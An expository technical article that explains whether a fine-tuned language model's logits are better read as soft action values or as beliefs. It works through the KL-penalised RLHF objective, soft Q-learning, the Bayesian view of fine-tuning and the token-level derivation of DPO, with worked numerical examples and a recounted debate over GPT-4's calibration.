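# Reading a fine-tuned language model's logits as soft action values or as beliefs

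## Logits before and after fine-tuning, and why their meaning is disputed

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every small unit that could come next. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next unit across a very large collection of text, and its probabilities are forecasts. A word given a probability of 30% should follow in about 30% of such cases. Developers then fine-tune the network, training it further to answer questions, follow instructions and produce responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. The network still computes a probability for every next unit by the same arithmetic, but researchers disagree about what that probability now measures. It may still be a forecast, or it may be closer to a score for how good the unit is as a move, which is called an action value in reinforcement learning (training by reward).

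The question matters because people use these probabilities to find out what a model believes. If a chatbot assigns 97% to "yes" when answering a medical question, that figure could reflect strong evidence or training that rewarded the model for committing to the more likely answer.

### Tokens, logits and temperature

The units are tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the vocabulary the network's last layer computes a real number, the logit. RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* describes this layer as a linear projection from the network's internal representation of the text to the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

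$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_a / T)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b / T)}$$

Here *s* is the context (all the text so far), *z_a* is the logit of token *a*, and *T* is the temperature, a number that whoever runs the model can set and that equals 1 unless they change it. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens:

| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2 | 67% | 87% | 51% |
| no | 1 | 24% | 12% | 31% |
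| perhaps | 0 | 9% | 2% | 19% |

Lowering the temperature *T* sharpens the distribution, and the top token's probability approaches 100% as *T* approaches zero. Adding the same constant to all three logits would leave every percentage unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. At temperature 1, a gap of one between two logits means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the token with the higher logit.

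To write a response, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and repeats. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

### What next-token training rewards

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a certain context occurs many times in the training text and that "yes" follows in 80% of cases and "no" in 20%. If the model puts probability *q* on "yes" and the rest on "no", its average loss there is

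$$-0.8 \log q - 0.2 \log (1-q)$$

With natural logarithms, the expected loss is 0.69 at *q* = 0.5, 0.64 at *q* = 0.95, and 0.50 at *q* = 0.8, where it is lowest. At *q* = 1, the loss would be infinite the first time "no" occurred.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on detecting language models' errors, states the general result. Up to a constant, the cross-entropy loss equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data distribution to the model's,

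$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they agree. Minimising the loss therefore means matching the frequencies in the text. The paper infers that the objective favours calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and observed frequencies, provided that the training data represent the task well. That proviso carries a lot of weight. Pretraining data consist of text, and the frequencies that a base model (one with pretraining only) learns to match are frequencies of things people wrote.

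### Completion, response and belief

Three quantities need separate names because people often confuse them. The *completion probability* of "yes" is the probability that a text beginning this way continues with "yes". The *response probability* is the probability that the model outputs "yes" when asked the question. The *belief* is the probability that "yes" is true, given the model's information. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes much the same distinction between completion, response and event distributions, and objects to work that treats them as interchangeable, because estimating how a text might continue is a different task from choosing an answer.

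For a base model at temperature 1, completion and response probabilities are the same number, since the model produces text by sampling from its own forecast. Belief is a different matter. Say that the model's information gives probability *p* to "yes" being true, and that the people whose writing it is forecasting write "yes" with probability *h* when it is true and *f* when it is false. A good forecast of the text is then

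$$c = p\,h + (1-p)\,f$$

The completion probability *c* equals *p* for every question only if *h* = 1 and *f* = 0, that is, if the writers always get it right. An answer key at the back of a textbook comes close to this. When the context makes it clear that an answer key follows, the only uncertainty left is about the answer itself, and the model's completion probability can stand in for its belief. If the writers are right nine times in ten, *c* is still fairly close to *p*; with *p* = 0.8, it is 0.74. The gap is much larger for a popular misconception. If "yes" is almost certainly false (*p* = 0.02) but 70% of writers assert it anyway, an excellent base model should put about 71% on "yes".

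A smaller complication is that the same answer can be worded in several ways, such as "Yes", "yes" or "It is". The probability of any one token leaves out the other wordings, which is one reason experimenters prefer multiple-choice questions with lettered answers.

Predicting text well also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities written in the text are good. Forecasters who write down their estimates may round them to the nearest 10%, and many people are overconfident. A base model that imitates such writers faithfully would reproduce both. The percentages it writes would then be poor predictions of events, even though its token probabilities would be well calibrated as predictions of text.

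### What fine-tuning changes

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how fine-tuning changes a model's response to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and various calendar facts, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives Bush's name and dates in office and stops. Both models begin with the right name, but Tülu gives it as the start of an answer rather than as the likely continuation of a document.

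Developers reach that result by several methods, usually in combination, and the methods differ in what they reward.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) keeps the cross-entropy loss but changes the training text. The model trains on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, and learns to predict the responses token by token. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks warns researchers to compute the loss only on the assistant's side of a conversation, and says that training on the whole transcript is by far the most common mistake he sees in such projects. With this restriction, SFT does not directly train the model's predictions of what users write. Its probabilities within a response are still forecasts, but of what a demonstrator would write. A demonstrator who is 80% sure of an answer may well give it without hedging, so these probabilities may not match the demonstrator's confidence.

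*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) brings in a reward. Lambert's outline has three steps: developers train a model that can follow instructions, collect people's judgements of which of two responses is better and fit a reward model to them, and then let the language model generate responses and adjust it towards those that score well. The reward is a single number for a whole response. In this setting the model's next-token distribution is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, with tokens as the actions and the text so far as the state. Because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, developers usually hold the policy near a *reference model*, a frozen copy from before this stage and in most cases the SFT model. For a prompt *x* and responses *y*, training maximises

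$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{ref}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*, and β sets its weight. A policy that exactly maximises this sum is soft-optimal, and a simple formula relates its logits to action values.

The penalty uses the same divergence as pretraining, but with the model as the first argument instead of the second. Suppose a reference model puts 80% on "yes" and 20% on "no". A tuned policy that drops "no" incurs a divergence of log(1/0.8), about 0.22, which is multiplied by β, and a modest reward can outweigh that. Under pretraining's cross-entropy, giving "no" zero probability when it makes up 20% of the data would make the loss infinite. RLHF therefore penalizes a model lightly for abandoning the less likely answer, but heavily for adopting an answer to which the reference model gave almost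 no probability.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs but needs no separate reward model, and in its basic form the model generates nothing during training. For each response in a pair, DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the tuned model's. The loss trains the model to increase this difference for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The coefficient β appears here too, multiplying both differences.

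*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with a program, such as a checker that compares a final math answer with the known solution, or a set of tests for code. Lambert describes it as the newest of the post-training methods. In the simplest form, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

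### The argument over GPT-4's calibration

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included a plot that started an argument about what a fine-tuned model's logits mean. On multiple-choice questions, the probability the pretrained model gave an answer matched how often answers with that probability were correct. After fine-tuning with RLHF, the match was visibly worse. In the online discussion, one reader guessed that RLHF was inadvertently training the model to lie.

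Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on early RLHF at OpenAI, disagreed. If a model gives A an 80% chance of being the right answer and B a 20% chance, a person asking the question wants to hear A, or better still "probably A", every time, rather than A four times out of five and B the fifth. RLHF trains for responses that people rate highly, so the tuned model should move all its probability onto the best response.

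One participant still found it curious that RLHF does not seem to be a proper scoring rule on factual questions (a reward that is highest, in expectation, when the reported probability equals the belief), and guessed that it would be better if it were. Christiano agreed that it probably is not, even when the model has to quantify its uncertainty, because a learned reward function makes poor quantitative trade-offs. He considered this a separate issue from the plot. A tuned model that must answer "yes" or "no" will give the more likely answer every time, so a plot that uses the probability of the answer token as a measure of confidence will show bad calibration. He argued that most agents, unlike pretrained models, do not say yes with the same probability that they assign to yes being true.

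A line of arithmetic backs this up. Let the reward be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the model say "yes" with probability *q* when its belief in "yes" is 0.8. The expected reward is

$$0.8\,q + 0.2\,(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6\,q$$

which keeps rising until *q* = 1. Under cross-entropy, the same 0.8 gave a best *q* of 0.8. *Express Your Doubts* arrives at the same expectation for models whose training objective is to predict the right response: their output should concentrate on the best guess, and its probability should run systematically higher than the chance that the guess is correct.

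A commenter who replied to him was not persuaded. The commenter granted that an agent says "yes" when it judges "yes" the best thing to say, but argued that the best answer differs from the correct one only if something besides factual accuracy affects which answer is best. When the only permitted replies are "yes" and "no", an ideal RLHF objective should reward only accuracy. If RLHF did amount to a proper scoring rule on factual questions, then with enough varied training data the model's probability of saying "yes" would match its belief. A gap between them would therefore mean that someone had elicited the probability badly or that the objective had not rewarded factual answers well enough. The commenter conceded that the gap might do little harm, since one could ask the model to state its confidence in words, but still thought it worth having logits that training directly pushes towards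 calibration.

Christiano and this commenter were partly discussing different objectives. A reward for correct answers depends only on factual accuracy, yet the arithmetic above shows that it still drives *q* to 1. The probabilities match only if the objective scores the probability itself, not just the answer drawn from it. Whether an "ideal" objective for yes/no questions should do this depends on how the logits will be used, since it helps a researcher who reads them considerably but doesn't help a user who reads only the answer.

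Christiano's critic mentioned, as a fallback, asking the model to state its confidence in words, but the stated number is also a response that fine-tuning can shape. Gwern, commenting on dynomight's 2023 blog post *Are language models good at making predictions*, observed that GPT-4's stated forecasts in one experiment clustered around 60%, and took this as a sign of tuning towards lukewarm agreement.

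The plot does not fit Christiano's account perfectly either. A model that always gave the most likely answer would give each option a probability of either 0 or 100%, but the tuned GPT-4 used the whole range between. Another reader pointed out that its calibration was much better for answers in the 10–40% band than for those in the 60–90% band, which a rule of always picking the most likely answer does not explain. The KL penalty could account for some of the spread, since it discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model that had divided its probability among the options. How much of the reference model's uncertainty remains would then depend on β and on how much more reward the most likely answer earns than the others.

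## How a reward objective with a KL penalty makes logits into soft action values

The KL penalty can leave a tuned model splitting its probability among answers of different quality. If the model is soft-optimal, the split follows a formula in which each token's logit is the log of the reference model's probability for that token plus a number that measures how good it is to choose that token.

### Text generation as a decision process

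Reinforcement learning describes a task by its states, the actions available in each state, a rule for the next state, and a reward. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to text generation. The state *s* is the context, the action *a* is the next token, and the next state, written *s* ⊕ *a*, is the context with that token appended. A special end token ends the response, and a length limit ensures that every response ends.

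This decision process is very simple. Picking the token "yes" always produces a context ending in "yes", whereas a robot that tries to step forward may slip. Each token also lengthens the context, so no state repeats within a response.

Reward models usually score whole responses, which leaves open how much reward each token gets. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025), a method for training language models with action values, gives the whole score to the last token and zero to the others. Its formulas also allow rewards before the last token, which suits tasks with several turns.

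The KL penalty divides up more naturally. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and for a response *y* to a prompt *x*

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The penalty therefore adds up token by token. When the tuned model gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, writing that token lowers the penalized reward by β log 2, or about 0.69β. Writing a token that the tuned model has made less likely raises the penalized reward.

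### The solution for a single token

Take a response only one token long. The policy has to choose probabilities π(*a*) that add up to one and maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{ref}(a)}$$

A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of the constraint. Adding λ(1 − Σπ(*a*)) to the objective and setting the derivative with respect to each π(*a*) to zero gives

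$$r(a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{ref}(a)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for π(*a*) gives π_ref(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/β) times a factor that is the same for every token. Since the probabilities must add up to one, that factor is 1/*Z*:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(a)\, \exp(r(a)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_{ref}(b)\, \exp(r(b)/\beta)$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on agents built from black-box models, includes a proof that needs no calculus. It rewrites the objective as

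$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique maximizer. Any other policy's objective is lower by β times its divergence from π\*.

The solution multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. One extra point of reward multiplies a token's odds relative to another token by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 55 at β = 0.25. A token with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

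The derivative equation also implies that, at the optimum, *r*(*a*) − β log(π\*(*a*)/π_ref(*a*)) equals β log *Z* for every token. If this difference were larger for one token than for another, the policy could improve its objective by shifting probability towards that token. The shared value is the soft state value *V*, the maximum expected reward minus KL penalty that a policy can achieve on this choice.

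### Working backwards through a longer response

For longer responses, start at the last position. Only one choice remains there, so the single-token solution applies, and its *V* gives what a soft-optimal policy will collect from that context. One position earlier, choosing token *a* brings the token's own reward plus the value of the context it leads to:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s \oplus a)$$

with *V* equal to zero after the end token. This *Q* is the soft action value. The choice at the earlier position is now a single-token problem with *Q* in the place of *r*, and it has the same solution:

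$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{ref}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{ref}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Repeating the step gives the values at each earlier position, back to the first token. Clavier and colleagues prove the result by this backward induction. Because responses have a maximum length, the proof doesn't need a discount factor, which keeps sums of reward finite in tasks that never end.

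A logit is a log-probability up to a constant that all tokens in the context share. Taking logarithms of the solution therefore gives the tuned model's logit for token *a*:

$$z_a = \log \pi_{ref}(a \mid s) + \frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta} + c(s)$$

This equation is the basis for reading a tuned model's logits as action values. The difference *Q* − *V*, called the soft advantage, equals β log(π\*/π_ref) for a soft-optimal model, so anyone with β and both sets of probabilities can compute it. DPO relies on the same relation.

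Because of the constant *c*(*s*), we can use the logits to measure how much better one token is than another in the same context, in units of β, but not to tell whether one context is better than another. Clavier and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to train a model by treating its logits as action values. If every reward is zero, the reference model is already optimal and training should not change it. But the straightforward loss was above zero for the reference model, because its logits include offsets that vary between contexts and do not fit the recursion for *Q*. Training would have adjusted these offsets, even though they have no effect on the policy, and would probably have disturbed the policy in the process. Clavier and colleagues therefore changed the loss to measure everything relative to the reference model's logits.

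When the whole reward *R* arrives at the end, the recursion collapses into one line:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{R}{\beta}\right) \,\middle|\, s, a\right]$$

The average is over the *reference* model's completions of the response after token *a*. A token is valuable if the reference model has a reasonable chance of continuing from it to a good response. Exponentiation gives the best completions far more weight than their frequency alone would.

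Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens, and Blondel and colleagues say that the computation needed to convert whole-response rewards into token values grows exponentially with the length. Training moves a network towards the solution without computing it explicitly, and how close the network gets depends on the training method. The formula does show that choosing one token at a time does not prevent planning, because the term *V*(*s* ⊕ *a*) adds the value of everything that may follow to the current token's logit.

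### How β can reverse a preference

In a two-step example, the first token is A or B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After A, it has a 0.1 probability of writing a continuation with reward 2 and a 0.9 probability of writing one with reward 0. After B, the reward is always 1.

At β = 1, the value of the context that follows A is

$$V(A) = \log(0.1\,e^{2} + 0.9\,e^{0}) = \log 1.639 = 0.494$$

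and *V*(B) is 1. Neither first token earns a reward of its own, so these are also the two action values. The tuned probability of A is

$$P(A) = \frac{0.5 \times 1.639}{0.5 \times 1.639 + 0.5 \times 2.718} = 0.376$$

At β = 0.25 the same calculation gives

$$V(A) = 0.25 \log(0.1\,e^{8} + 0.9) = 1.425$$

and *P*(A) = 0.846. The rewards and the reference model have not changed, but the preference has flipped from B to A. Other values of β show the whole course:

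| β | V(A) | V(B) | Tuned probability of A | Probability of the better continuation, after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.219 | 1 | 48.0% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.494 | 1 | 37.6% | 45% |
| 0.455 | 1.000 | 1 | 50.0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 1.425 | 1 | 84.6% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.770 | 1 | 99.95% | over 99.99% |

Each figure for *V*(A) is the tuned model's expected reward after writing A minus the KL penalty, rather than the expected reward alone. The reference model averages 0.2 after writing A. At β = 1, the tuned model chooses the better continuation 45% of the time and averages 0.90, and subtracting the penalty of 0.41 leaves 0.49. At β = 0.25, it averages 1.99 with a penalty of 0.57. As β grows, *V*(A) falls towards the reference model's average of 0.2, because the penalty keeps the tuned model closer to the reference. As β shrinks, *V*(A) rises towards 2, the highest possible reward, and exceeds *V*(B)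 once β is below 1/log 9, or about 0.455.

A tuned model's preference for one token over another does not by itself show which one leads to the better response. In this example, the best response begins with A at every β, but at β = 1 the tuned model still favors B, because it would have to depart far from the reference model to write the good continuation after A.

The reference term can similarly make logits misleading. Suppose the reference model had chosen A 90% of the time instead of 50%. The tuned model's logit for A would then be higher than its logit for B because A was likely before training, even though A's action value is still only half of B's. At β = 1, the tuned model would choose A with probability 0.84.

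### Two conventions for Q

Published formulas differ on where to put that reference term. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, define a modified reward, *r*(*s*,*a*) + β log π_ref(*a*|*s*), and compute action values from it. The reference term then sits inside *Q*, and the optimal policy is simply

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_{fold}(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Q_{fold}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{ref}(a \mid s)$$

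With this folded *Q*, the logits alone are *Q*/β up to a constant. Both conventions give the same policy and the same *V*, but their *Q* values can rank tokens differently. In the variant where the reference model starts with A 90% of the time, at β = 1, the unfolded values are 0.49 for A and 1 for B, while the folded values are 0.39 for A and −1.30 for B.

Clavier and colleagues use both versions, and they fold in the reference term for a practical reason. If a network outputs the unfolded *Q*, sampling a token also requires running the reference model and knowing β. With the reference term included, sampling requires only the network's own softmax, as in an ordinary language model.

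The logits are thus action values under the folded convention, where a token also gets credit for being likely under the reference model. Everywhere else in this discussion, *Q* is the unfolded value, which excludes log π_ref, to separate what the reward contributed from what the reference model already predicted.

### Where soft values came from

The recursion is older than fine-tuned language models, and one of its early uses was in forecasting. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) wanted to infer goals from behavior, such as which costs a helicopter pilot was trying to keep low, given recordings of the pilot's control. Many randomized policies reproduce the average features of the recordings, so the method picks the one with the most entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the data. It also lets each action depend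 only on what the agent has seen so far. Solving this problem with Lagrange multipliers gives action probabilities proportional to exp(*Q*) and a backward recursion for *Q* and *V*. Replacing the logarithm of summed exponentials in the recursion with an ordinary maximum gives value iteration, the classic algorithm for finding the best policy.

Ziebart and colleagues also prove that this distribution minimises the worst-case log loss of someone predicting the agent's actions. Pretraining uses the same loss, but for predicting text. A probability proportional to exp(*Q*) can therefore be either a forecast of what an agent will do or a rule for what to do, and you can't tell which from the formula alone.

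Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, turned the recursion into a learning algorithm for neural networks, soft Q-learning, and tested it on simulated swimming and walking robots. Their objective adds α times the policy's entropy to the reward at every step. As α goes to zero, the soft maximum becomes a hard one. They wanted the policy to be random because a robot that has learned all the ways of moving forward explores better, and is a better starting point for later training, than one that has learned only the best way.

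The KL divergence from a uniform distribution over *N* tokens is log *N* minus the entropy, so an entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference model, apart from a constant. The constant would not affect the optimal policy if all responses had the same length. But response length depends on the model, so dropping the constant adds a reward of β log *N* for every extra token.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, brought this work together under a probabilistic interpretation. Each step gets a yes/no variable, "this step was optimal", which is true with probability exp(*r*). (Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward keeps this probability at or below 1.) Bayes' rule then gives the distribution over the agent's actions, assuming every step was optimal. This distribution has the same form as π\*, and *Q* becomes the log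 probability that this step and all later ones are optimal, given the current state and action. Levine assumes a uniform prior over actions and notes that any other prior can be absorbed into the reward, which is the folded convention again.

### The Bayesian reading

With a language model in place of the uniform prior, Levine's construction becomes a rival account of what fine-tuning does. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take the reference model as a prior over responses and exp(*r*/β) as the evidence that the reward supplies. The posterior is

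$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

This is the single-token solution with whole responses as the actions. The two-step example has three possible responses: A with the better continuation (reference probability 0.05), A with the worse one (0.45), and B (0.5). Multiplying these probabilities by exp(*r*) at β = 1 and rescaling gives 0.170, 0.207 and 0.624. Apart from rounding, the first two add up to the 0.376 that the backward calculation gave for A. At each token, log π_ref is the log prior, *Q*/β is the log likelihood of the evidence, and the tuned logit is their sum.

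A soft-optimal model produces the same distribution of responses as filtering the reference model's output, but without discarding any responses. The filter keeps each response with probability exp((*r* − 2)/β), where 2 is the highest reward available. At β = 1 it keeps every response worth 2, 37% of those worth 1 and 14% of those worth 0. Of the responses it keeps, 37.6% begin with A.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to use models that predict text, takes the same view, treating the reward as the log likelihood and the pretrained model as the prior, though in practice the prior is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. A stronger penalty gives the evidence less weight and so makes the update smaller, while having no penalty amounts to treating the evidence as certain.

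The evidence, however, is about whether a response deserves approval, not about the claim in the response. A posterior probability of 0.9 for "yes" means that nine in ten of the reference model's responses that pass the filter would be "yes". This probability equals the model's belief that "yes" is true only if the reference model and the reward both have the right form.

At the optimum, the two readings give identical probabilities for the tuned model, so measuring those probabilities could not distinguish the readings. This agreement depends on tokens being appended deterministically. Suppose instead that the split after A comes from outside the model, because A is a query to a search engine that returns a result worth 2 with probability 0.1 and a useless one otherwise. The model cannot make the good result more likely, so the query is worth 0.2 at any β. The policy that maximises reward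 minus the KL penalty now chooses A with probability 0.04 at β = 0.25. Bayesian conditioning on a good outcome still gives 0.846, because most of the cases that began with A and ended well did so by luck.

Levine describes this fault in general terms. Under random dynamics, plain inference treats chance outcomes as partly controllable, which produces risk-seeking behavior. Holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting inference change only the actions fixes this, and *Q* then uses the ordinary expected value of the next state. The problem doesn't arise for a model that only writes text, but it does for one that calls tools or talks with people, so the action-value formula needs the expected value there too.

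*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticises Levine's framing for "a clear and simple shortcoming". The paper defines reinforcement learning as learning to control an *unknown* system, and exponentiating known rewards ignores what an agent has yet to find out. The criticism applies less to the formula for π\*, because the formula assumes known rewards and the rule for the next context is perfectly known.

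### Whether good actions should be random

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, which they call distribution collapse. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this. They write that one would not want a model to produce only a single response, even if it really were the best. They also report that a method which minimises a different divergence, and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, performs about as well as the usual objective. They credit the divergence term with the success of fine-tuning, since removing it causes collapse and the other method works without reinforcement learning.

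Even in the Bayesian view, avoiding collapse depends on the choice of β. As β shrinks, the posterior concentrates on the best response, just as a reward maximiser would, and at β = 0.1 the example's model puts nearly all its probability on one response. The paper acknowledges that its perspective so far gives little guidance on choosing such settings. The perspective also doesn't explain why reward during RLHF has been observed to rise roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

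In online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected, much as Christiano did in the argument over GPT-4's calibration, that an agent's best action need not be random, so in practice training should often aim for a policy with no entropy. The commenter granted that randomness helps when someone samples many attempts at a problem and the model has no memory of the earlier ones, but argued that the reward should then account for this, for example by rewarding a solution given that the previous attempts failed. Someone who wants ten different drafts should likewise put diversity into the reward, since staying close to web text is a strange way to get it. The commenter saw the penalty mainly as a practical aid that keeps the model exploring and slows changes in the policy enough for the reward model to keep up.

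The two-step example supports part of this objection. Its rewards are fixed and known, so the 38% on A at β = 1 does not reflect uncertainty about which response is best. The probability is spread out only because of the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The Bayesian side had two answers. First, people may never be able to give reliable feedback on a goal as hard as telling the truth, in which case staying close to existing text protects against a model that learns to exploit errors in its reward. Second, Korbak and colleagues grant in a footnote that a user who wants a summary or a translation may care only about the single best one, but point out that a model that keeps its full distribution also keeps a measure of its own uncertainty, which tends to be well calibrated in larger models. In the discussion, a defender of the paper attributed the disagreement to different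 views of what a language model should be. Staying near the original distribution may be only a means to an end for a decision-maker acting in the world, but it may be valuable in itself for a system meant to answer questions from recorded human knowledge.

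## How DPO fits token values from preferences over whole responses

The formula for π\* derives a policy from a known reward. DPO uses it in reverse. It treats the model in training as soft-optimal for some unknown reward, and adjusts the model until this implied reward predicts people's choices between pairs of responses. People judge whole responses, but the trained model assigns a probability to every token. Whether the changes in those probabilities measure each token's value depends partly on algebra and partly on how neural networks generalise.

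### From choices to reward differences

DPO needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The probability that someone prefers response *y*₁ to response *y*₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

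Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these chances, so comparisons can show how much better one response is than another but not how good either is.

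*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) combines this model with the soft-optimal policy for whole responses. Solving that policy's formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The normaliser *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Writing *y_w* for the chosen response and *y_l* for the rejected one, the predicted probability of the choice is σ(*m*), with

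$$m = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here π_θ, the model in training, replaces π\*. The quantity *r̂*, or β log(π_θ/π_ref), is the implicit reward, and *m* is the margin between two implicit rewards. The DPO loss is −log σ(*m*), averaged over the pairs.

With β = 0.1, a common setting, a model that has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one has a margin of only 0.14, which gives the observed choice a probability of 53%. A probability of 73% requires the relative odds of the two responses to shift by a factor of about 22,000. If each response has 50 tokens, a change of about 10% in each token's probability is enough to produce that shift.

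### The same loss, token by token

The 2023 derivation treats a whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss for a model that chooses one token at a time. They keep the reference term inside *Q*, the folded convention, and start from the recursion for action values (the Bellman equation):

$$Q_{fold}(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{ref}(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_{t+1})$$

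Inverting it gives the reward of a single token:

$$r(s_t,a_t) = Q_{fold}(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log \pi_{ref}(a_t \mid s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$$

For a soft-optimal policy, *Q*_fold(*s_t*,*a_t*) equals *V*(*s_t*) + β log π\*(*a_t*|*s_t*). Substituting this leaves the policy, the reference model and two state values:

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$$

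Now add up the rewards over the response. Each state value after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign as the value of the context that a token leads to and once with a plus sign as the value of the context in which the model picks the next token. These pairs cancel. The value after the end token is zero, so only the value of the prompt is left:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V(s_0) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

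Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so *V*(*s*₀) cancels in the Bradley–Terry model just as β log *Z*(*x*), which is equal to it, did before. The token log-ratios sum to the log-ratio of the whole response, so the loss is also the same and training doesn't change. But the token-level derivation shows that if the model reached the optimum, each term in that sum would be the soft advantage of its token.

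Folding the reference term into the action value doesn't change this result. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) keeps the term separate and reaches the same token-level policy.

In Rafailov and colleagues' summary of the original derivation, the closed form for the policy has exp(*r*) instead of exp(*r*/β), and the formula for the reward ends in −*Z*(*x*) instead of +β log *Z*(*x*). Their final loss also has π\* where it should have the model in training. These errors don't affect the argument.

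Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) independently derived the token-level loss in *DPO Meets PPO* and kept a term that shows where the loss would fail. If the next context were partly random, the sum would include, for each step, the difference between the expected value of the next context and the value of the one that came up. This difference is zero for plain text. For a model that queries a search engine, the difference comes from chance in the search results, and the DPO loss would credit the query for it.

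### Which rewards DPO can represent

Ordinary reward models can give any number to any response, whereas DPO's rewards have to be log-ratios of two probability distributions. Rafailov and colleagues' Theorem 1 establishes that this restriction costs nothing as far as preferences are concerned. For any reference model and any β above zero, every class of token rewards consistent with the Bradley–Terry model contains one of the form

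$$\hat r(s,a) = \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) - \beta \log \pi_{ref}(a \mid s)$$

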